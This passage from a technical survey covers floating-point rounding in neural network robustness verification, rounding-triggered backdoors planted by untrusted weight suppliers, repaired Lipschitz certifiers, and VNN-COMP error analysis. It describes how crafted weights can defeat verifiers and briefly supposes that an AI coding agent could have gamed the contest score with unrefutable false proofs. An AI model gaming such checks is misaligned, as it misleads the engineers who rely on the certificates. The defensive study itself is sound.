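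A verifier could try to follow the program's rounding step by step. Using intervals that allow for rounding, it computes that (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ lies between 0 and 2, which includes both the exact result, 1, and the computed result, 0. For (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1, it gets exactly 1, which excludes the 0 that a program using the first order would return. Bounds for one order of summation may therefore not be valid for another. The number of orders grows very fast with the number of terms, and there are already 34,459,425 ways to add ten numbers in pairs, counting a + b and b + a as the same. Zombori and colleagues point out that a program that adds in parallel may use a different order each time it runs, and that a verifier would have to cover all of them.

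Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists α,β-CROWN and Marabou among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations, so their guarantees do not extend to every deployment. Murray also describes earlier work on backdoors triggered by the computing environment, such as the order of summation or the number of digits, rather than by a pattern in the input. A verifier that models one program accurately would still miss such a backdoor if the customer runs a different program.

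### A certifier with a verified program

The run-time check by Leino and colleagues, which uses a Lipschitz bound, seems a good candidate for practical soundness because it is short and cautious. Let m(x) be the predicted class's margin over a rival, and let L be a limit on how much that margin can change per unit of L2 distance. The check certifies the input x at radius ε if, for every rival,

m(x) > L·ε

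The program computes L from the weights. Each layer has a norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, and ReLU never increases a distance. The layers before the last can therefore stretch a distance by at most the product of their norms. L is that product times the length of the difference between the two classes' output weight vectors.

Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in Leino and colleagues' program. One was a rounding error that made the program compute L as zero for a network with extremely small weights, and so certify every answer at every radius. Another was a bug that certified any input whose scores were all equal, even though such an input lies on a class boundary.

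The third flaw came from a small constant that the program added to avoid dividing by zero. This constant made L too small for layers with small weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and rescaled two of its layers without meaningfully changing its true sensitivity. The program then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

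They also replaced the method of computing norms. The old method approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early gives a value of L that is too small. Their method, Gram iteration, approaches it from above. It repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose, which squares the norm each time. The program then computes a simple upper bound on the norm of the final matrix and takes square roots to get a very tight upper bound on the original norm.

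Tobler and colleagues wrote the certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks mathematical proofs about the code. The certifier stores numbers as exact fractions, which avoids floating-point rounding. Computing the norms for a CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours, but certifying each answer then took about 8 milliseconds. The certified accuracy was at most 0.22 percentage points below the figure from Leino and colleagues' program on the same networks.

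This certifier eliminates rounding from the verifier's side only. Its proof still treats the network as exact, as Tobler and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why the slack does not absorb the rounding

A Lipschitz check uses L, the steepest possible slope anywhere in the input space, so the margin almost always falls by less than L·ε within the ball. The difference may always be larger than the rounding errors, in which case the certificates would still hold for the running network. Murray tested this on Tobler and colleagues' certifier and their three networks.

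Murray first searched for false certificates of any size. Starting from a test image, Murray found an input in another class, then repeatedly halved the distance between the two until they were almost identical but still on opposite sides of the decision boundary. The search stopped after 30 false certificates for each network. Their L2 radii ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, and even the largest is nearly 2,000 times smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary digital image.

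Any check of this form will have such cases. As ε approaches zero, so does L·ε, but the rounding error does not, because rounding can change a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The function the running network computes therefore has no Lipschitz constant, so increasing L would not solve the problem.

The second search attacked every certified test image at the standard radii (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10), using only pixel values that an ordinary image file can store. It found no false certificates for the three networks. An attack could refute a certificate only if the rounding errors at the original and attacked images exceeded both the amount by which the original passed the check and the amount by which L·ε overstates the fall in the margin.

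Murray then altered the weights much as in the three-unit example, so that one layer adds a large constant and the next removes it. Constants have no slope, so this does not affect L, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. Tobler and colleagues' certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images at the standard radius, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates. It refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) on Fashion-MNIST and 370 (7.9%) on CIFAR-10, though the true numbers may be higher.

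### A check that allows for rounding

Murray's repaired check keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and treats rounding separately. Let m̂ be the margin that the running network computes. Let E₀ be a limit on its rounding error at the input x, and E₁ a limit that holds everywhere in the ball. The argument for any other input x′ in the ball has three steps:

1. The computed margin at x′ is at least m(x′) − E₁.
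2. The exact margin m(x′) is at least m(x) − L·ε.
3. The exact margin m(x) is at least m̂(x) − E₀.

The class therefore cannot change in the ball if, for every rival class,

m̂(x) − L·ε − E₀ − E₁ > 0

In the altered three-unit network, the computed margin at x = −0.95 is 8. L is 19, so L·ε is 1.9 at radius 0.1. Rounding to a multiple of 8 can cause an error of up to about 4 at each of the two inputs. The left side is 8 − 1.9 − 4 − 4 = −1.9, so the certificate fails the check. Without the large constants, the computed margin is 4.05 and the rounding errors are below one millionth, so the certificate passes.

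For a real network, the program calculates the limits on rounding layer by layer. Each layer can stretch the error it receives, by roughly its norm, and adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. For a sum of n products in float32, the new error is at most

((1 + 2⁻²⁴)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values)

This holds for every order of summation, so the program does not need the network's order as an input. With 3,072 products, the first factor is about 0.018%. The program also checks that no number in the ball can grow too large for the format to store.

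The repaired check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it certified nothing at the standard radii for the three altered networks. The table gives certified accuracy for networks without such alterations:

| Test set | L2 radius | Exact-arithmetic check | Repaired check | Repaired check with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
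| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS (particle physics data) | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST (letters and digits, 62 classes) | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |

The last column uses a second run of the network in double precision, which has 53 significant binary digits. Comparing the two runs shows how far rounding moved the values at the test image, which is usually much less than the worst case. An engineer can run this comparison before deployment, when there is time for extra calculation.

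The loss from allowing for rounding is small except on CIFAR-10. The bounds on rounding error grow with the input's norm, which on average is nearly three times as large for a CIFAR-10 image as for an EMNIST image. The CIFAR-10 radius is also less than half the EMNIST radius, so L·ε is small compared with the allowance for rounding. Network size does not explain the difference, because the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers.

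Other verifiers that allow for rounding can lose far more. GPUPoly, which charges for rounding at every product in its analysis, had a certified accuracy of 41.26% on the same CIFAR-10 network in exact arithmetic. With an allowance for float32 rounding, this fell to 3.00%, even though Murray had set the allowance too low in GPUPoly's favour. (GPUPoly used an L∞ box that fits inside the L2 ball, so the task was somewhat easier.)

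Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an ordinary Python program with no formal proof of correctness. The theory assumes standard rounding and activation functions that add no rounding, such as ReLU. TensorFlow departs from the standard by replacing extremely small float32 numbers with zero, and Murray extends the theory to that case with a pen-and-paper proof. The theory still does not cover special hardware routines that combine several operations.

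### Trusted and untrusted networks

Rounding is a minor threat to certificates at ordinary radii for an honestly trained float32 network. Murray's failed search is some evidence for this, and the repaired check is stronger evidence because it gives proofs. With measurements, the check confirmed all but 9 of 9,574 certificates on MNIST and all but 67 of 8,365 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it left 1,317 of 4,612 unconfirmed, but many of those are probably true, since the bounds on rounding error assume the worst case at every layer.

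Jia and Rinard's false certificates also came from networks that nobody had tampered with, but their method needs an image tuned to the edge of what the verifier can certify. An ordinary test image is unlikely to lie there by chance. Jia and Rinard say that verifying at a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 does not guarantee robustness, because nobody has proved that the gap is wide enough and an attacker who controls the weights can amplify the errors. This margin would probably be enough for a network that nobody has tampered with, but the repaired check comes with a proof.

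Lower precision weakens this reassurance. Manino and colleagues note that hardware makers favour formats with 16 or even 8 bits. With 16-bit floating point, Murray found false certificates on the original networks at radii from about 0.0004 to 0.009, the largest of which is no longer negligible next to a standard radius of 0.141. Neither the repaired check nor GPUPoly certified anything at this precision, so no available proof covers this case. For a sum of 3,072 products, the worst-case rounding factor rises from 0.018% at 32 bits to about 350% at 16 bits.

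A real-number certificate offers little protection when the network comes from an untrusted supplier. The supplier can choose weights that make the running program differ from the exact network, and can test the result against public verifiers before submitting it. Accuracy on ordinary test images may not reveal the difference. In Zombori and colleagues' example, the certificates were wrong for nearly every image, far more than the 0.25% to 7.9% that Murray's search refuted. Looking for suspiciously large weights may catch a careless supplier, but Zombori and colleagues showed that the weights can be made to look more ordinary. An inspector should require a check that allows for rounding in the deployed format, and treat failure to certify as a reason to reject the network.

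### Fixed orders and fixed-point arithmetic

A fixed order of operations would make the running network a single function that gives everyone the same output for the same input. A backdoor could then no longer depend on the order in which a particular machine adds numbers. *TAO* (2025) reports that systems that remove this variation exist, but that they run slower and take more engineering effort.

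However, a fixed order does not remove rounding, and the altered three-unit network gives its wrong answer in a fixed order. Zombori and colleagues conjecture that an attacker could exploit any fixed order, so the verifier would also have to model the rounding in that order.

One way to do this is to verify the program's code instead of the network's formula. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools returned a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest. About one in five verdicts was wrong, so this approach is not yet a practical substitute for a network verifier.

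Fixed-point arithmetic solves more of the problem. It stores each number as a whole number of equal steps, such as 1/256, so addition is exact in any order as long as no total exceeds the permitted range. The program may still round products to a multiple of that step, but it does so at known points and by a known rule, so a verifier can include the rounding in its analysis.

Jia and Rinard describe a way to get the same benefit on floating-point hardware. When every weight and hidden value is a multiple of 1/256, every exact sum of products is a multiple of 1/65,536. If the accumulated floating-point error is less than half that step, rounding the result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum, regardless of the order of addition. Binarised networks, whose weights and hidden values have only two levels, are an extreme case, and verifiers can already analyse them exactly.

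The certificate must then be for the fixed-point network, because rounding a trained network's weights to multiples of 1/256 produces a different function. As with a pruned network, a certificate for the original does not carry over without a bound on the difference. Coarser steps may also reduce accuracy, and Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that robust training had been studied much less for such networks than for ordinary ones. Fixed-point arithmetic in the network does not prevent rounding errors in the verifier, which also needs exact arithmetic or bounds that allow for those errors.

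## Mistakes made by the verifiers themselves

Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it once, but a result of "proved" usually comes with nothing to check, so the engineer has to trust the program.

A false proof is hard to notice because the true answer is usually unknown, and only a counterexample can refute it. Suppose a faulty verifier treats h3 in the three-unit network as always off and certifies class A at x = 0 with radius 1. About one in 19 random inputs in that ball belongs to class B, so a few dozen tests would probably expose the error. In a ball around an image with thousands of values, the region that contradicts the certificate can be so small that random tests and attacks both miss it.

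### How the competition scores answers

VNN-COMP, the annual verification contest, offers the best evidence on how often verifiers make mistakes, because it runs many verifiers on the same problems. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) give the scoring rules in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, and the rules stayed the same in 2025 and 2026. A verifier gains 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and loses 150 for an incorrect result. A timeout or a crash scores zero. If q is the chance that the organisers will mark an answer as incorrect, answering raises the expected score when 10(1 − q) > 150q, or q < 6.25%.

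The competition organisers do not know the true answer to most of the questions. If one verifier reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, they run the network on the counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, the proof was false, and they penalise the verifier that reported the proof. Otherwise, they penalise the verifier that reported the counterexample. On these questions, a false proof therefore goes unpenalised unless another verifier finds a counterexample.

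In the 2026 contest, the vision transformer benchmark had 200 properties. Its makers had removed those that simple bounds could prove and nearly all those for which a strong attack found a counterexample. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 and received the top score, as would a program that always printed "proved". α,β-CROWN, which won the contest overall, proved 123, and no other verifier proved more than 111.

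ACT's other results cast doubt on whether it has a better method for transformers. On a benchmark of CIFAR-100 image classifiers, it proved 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. Ladner and colleagues repeat a warning from the benchmark's makers that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

Competing teams sometimes find bugs in each other's verifiers. In 2024 the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou could report false proofs on a transformer benchmark. Marabou had passed the problem to the commercial solver Gurobi, which reported that no counterexample existed in cases where the teams expected one. The Marabou team had not fixed the bug when Brix and colleagues published their report.

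Not every penalty reflects an error in a verifier's reasoning. In 2024 the organisers penalised NeuralSAT and CORA for correct answers in the wrong format, and NeuralSAT finished last with a score of zero. The organisers later published corrected results.

### What the 2025 errors were

In 2025 the organisers noticed that a counterexample could change the network's answer on one computer but not on another, because of rounding. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored that year's contest twice, once with an exact check of counterexamples and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The verifiers received credit for the same number of counterexamples both times, but with the tolerance, those counterexamples refuted more proofs:

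| Verifier | Incorrect results, exact check | Incorrect results, with tolerance | Proofs refuted only with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 382 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The other two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, had no incorrect results under either check.

SobolBox accounts for most of the errors, though its maker, Sarthak Das, calls its proofs "high-confidence but unsound". It samples inputs, uses optimisation to push the network's outputs as high and as low as it can, and reports a proof if the range it has found contains no violation. That range can miss the worst output because it covers only the outputs SobolBox has found.

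All 382 of the SobolBox proofs in the last column concern safeNLP, the benchmark of boxes around sentence embeddings. SobolBox reported proofs for 795 of the benchmark's 1,080 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 647 and four other verifiers reported between 636 and 647. At least 362 of SobolBox's proofs therefore conflict with a counterexample from α,β-CROWN, and most of these proofs are very probably false. They still earned points under the exact check, and SobolBox scored 6,950 on this benchmark, compared with −54,170 when the tolerance was applied.

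All 19 of NNV's refuted proofs are on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, where it reported 190 proofs and no counterexamples. α,β-CROWN reported 100 proofs and 29 counterexamples on the same 200 properties, so their results must conflict on at least 19 of them. One of NNV's methods, conformal prediction, draws samples and gives only a probabilistic guarantee. It probably produced many of the 190 proofs, since α,β-CROWN proved only about half as many. NNV still came first on this benchmark under the exact check.

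Some of the remaining refuted proofs may have been right, because no counterexample to them passed the exact check. CORA's 18 and NeuralSAT's 12 are on SoundnessBench, a benchmark designed to expose false proofs, where α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to all 50 properties. PyRAT's two concern small camera movements.

### Why the organisers changed the tolerance

A tolerance can make a true property false. In the three-unit network, class A holds at x = 0 with radius 0.8947, because the lowest score in that ball is 17 − 19 × 0.8947 = 0.0007. If the organisers let the input exceed the radius by 0.0001, x = 0.8948 is allowed, and its score of −0.0012 puts it in class B. One verifier could then prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the relaxed one, and both could count as correct.

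For 2026, Ladner and colleagues removed the tolerance on inputs. A counterexample must lie exactly inside the permitted region, so x = 0.8948 would now be invalid. The organisers then run the network with a fixed version of the software and sort the counterexamples that pass the input check by their outputs:

- If the outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample is correct. It earns 10 points and refutes any proof of that property.
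- If the outputs violate the property only when the organisers allow an error of 0.0001, the counterexample is "correct with tolerance". It also earns 10 points but cannot refute a proof.

Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, but a verifier no longer loses 150 points for a correct proof because a competitor found an input that almost violates the property. Under the new rule, however, a competitor may find a very narrow violation and still be unable to refute a false proof that the property holds. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in such borderline cases depends on the software the organisers chose.

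### What the 2026 errors were

Eight of the 13 verifiers had incorrect results in the main part of the 2026 contest:

| Verifier | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Slanted digits (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
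| SobolBox | 2 | Generated road scenes |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These totals combine false proofs with invalid and missing counterexamples. Agate's errors are mostly or entirely invalid counterexamples. The organisers accepted none of its counterexamples, and its maker, David Shriver, reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out.

Some of the other errors can be classified by counting. Three verifiers settled all 186 properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. ACT found 46 of the 47 counterexamples, so at most one of its three errors on these networks can be a false proof. SobolBox's two errors are probably false proofs, given how it works. SobolBox also reported nine proofs on the road scenes, one more than the best sound verifiers found, and the extra proof earned points because nobody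 refuted it.

NeuralSAT and nnenum had no errors on safeNLP in 2025. The exact check on inputs may explain many of their new errors, since rounding can push a counterexample on the edge of the input box just outside it. But the published totals are also compatible with false proofs.

The verifiers other than Agate gave 24,126 correct answers and 180 incorrect ones, an error rate of 0.7%. This rate includes only the errors that somebody caught, and many of those were probably not false proofs.

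### Tests with known answers

A benchmark can reveal more errors if its makers know the right answers. SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed, uses properties with planted counterexamples that are hard to find with standard attacks. A verifier that reports a proof merely because it found no counterexample will therefore often be wrong on this benchmark.

Planted counterexamples are easy to hide because the networks have about 12,000 input values. Even a region that spans 90% of a box in every direction would fill only about one part in 10⁵⁴⁹ of the box's volume. In 2026, SuperSimple, which relies on a standard attack to find counterexamples, found none on the benchmark's 60 properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45, proved 14, and gave one incorrect answer, its only one in the contest.

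SAT ReLU, proposed by Edoardo Manino, builds networks from logical formulas. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false", and at least one of the three conditions in each clause must hold. Manino generated 50 formulas that can be satisfied by some choice of true and false values and 50 that cannot. He turned each formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false.

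ReLU units can represent such a formula exactly. For the clause above, one suitable unit is

ReLU(c − a − b)

With inputs of 0 and 1, this equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise. The first output can be 1 minus the sum of all such units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. But the verifier may choose any input between 0 and 1, so the network also needs a way to reject fractions. For each input x, it can compute

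ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

This is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these values. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so one exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If an attack stops at 0.99 instead of 1, the second output is 0.01, so the attack has not found a counterexample.

In 2026 the verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Bright and vibecheck answered all 100 questions correctly. CORA proved the property for all 50 unsatisfiable formulas but made one mistake on the 50 satisfiable ones. SuperSimple made 14 mistakes, although it computes its bounds with the same library as α,β-CROWN. In 2025 SobolBox gave 33 incorrect answers and 10 correct ones. For 2026 Das added to SobolBox a separate search for problems of this kind, which never reports a proof, and it found 49 of the 50 counterexamples without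 an error.

Neither benchmark tests everything a verifier does. SAT ReLU networks have a single hidden layer, and SoundnessBench uses only common operations. Marabou's false proofs occurred on transformers, which use operations that neither benchmark includes.

Manino and colleagues also established the correct answers in advance for NeuroCodeBench 2.0. General software verifiers gave incorrect verdicts on 3% of that benchmark's tasks. Some of the correct answers follow from how the program was built, as in SAT ReLU. Others come from trying every input, which is possible for a function of one float32 number because a float32 has only about 4.3 billion possible values.

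The tools made these errors with settings that their own developers had chosen for a software verification contest. Supplying explicit code for functions such as tanh made little difference. Publishing the tests did help, and most of the tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the first version of the benchmark appeared. But when Manino and colleagues tested versions of one tool, ESBMC, going back to 2018, they found that newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

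### A verifier written by an AI agent

The runner-up in 2026, vibecheck, was largely the work of an AI coding agent. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. It combines several known methods, including straight-line bounds and branch and bound. It scored 2,278.6 points in the main part of the contest, compared with 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN, and gave no incorrect results.

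Ladner and colleagues describe no separate test of vibecheck's soundness, but the contest results provide some evidence that it is sound. The verifier answered every SAT ReLU question correctly. It also did not prove more properties than α,β-CROWN on any of the 30 benchmarks, whereas unsound verifiers tend to stand out by proving too many.

The lack of penalties is weaker evidence than it seems, because vibecheck could report a false proof only where a counterexample existed and it missed it. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to at least 22 properties for which vibecheck found none (14 on traffic signs, 6 on SoundnessBench and 2 on malware). vibecheck correctly gave no answer in these cases. But if we treat them as independent trials, 22 successes are compatible with an error rate of up to about 13% on such properties.

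Human programmers also write verifiers with bugs, so the same caution applies to the other verifiers. An AI agent might also improve its score by exploiting the rules. If Wehbe and Bak's agent had only the score to go by, a false proof that no competitor could refute would have looked like progress. There is no sign that this happened.

### Checking the proofs

Running a second verifier can catch some errors, but two verifiers may share the same faulty component. At least four of the 2026 entrants use Gurobi, the solver involved in Marabou's false proofs.

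A verifier can also test its own bounds. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the network's values stay within the calculated ranges. In the three-unit network at radius 1, this check would catch a verifier that holds h3 at 0, because h3 = 4 at x = 1. The check can detect a wrong bound even if the class does not change. But it covers only the sampled inputs, and ACT still had ten incorrect results.

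A stronger remedy is for the verifier to output its proof so that a small, independent program can check it. For the three-unit network at radius 0.84, the verifier would record the split on h3 and a reason for the bound in each case. With h3 on, for example, the score is 17 − 19x, and multiplying 0.84 − x ≥ 0 by 19 shows that the score is at least 1.04.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover the ball, that each formula follows from the network's weights, and that the sums are right. It does not have to search for a split or a multiplier, so it can be much simpler than the verifier. It can also use exact fractions to avoid rounding. If a bug made the verifier leave out the case where h3 is on, the checker would reject the proof.

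The main drawback of proofs is their size, because a proof must cover every piece that remains after splitting. Reluplex needed about 1.5 million splits for one property of the ACAS Xu networks. Several research groups have built verifiers that produce proofs. Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring proofs as a longer-term goal for the contest, as do Ladner and colleagues. In 2026, a verifier could still earn its points by reporting "proved" without supplying a proof.

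The alternative is to prove that the verifier's code is correct, as Tobler and colleagues did for their run-time certifier. Individual answers then need no proof, but every change to the code requires a new correctness proof. Proving correctness is much harder for a verifier that combines branch and bound, graphics-processor code and a commercial solver. Formally verifying a small proof checker is more realistic, and the verifier itself could then remain complicated.

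Neither kind of proof helps if the software misreads the property it is supposed to check. Until 2026, the contest's file format for properties had no precise definition and no standard parser, so each team wrote its own, and these parsers differed slightly in what they accepted. The new version has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers for several programming languages. An engineer still has to check that the property in the file is the one the application needs.
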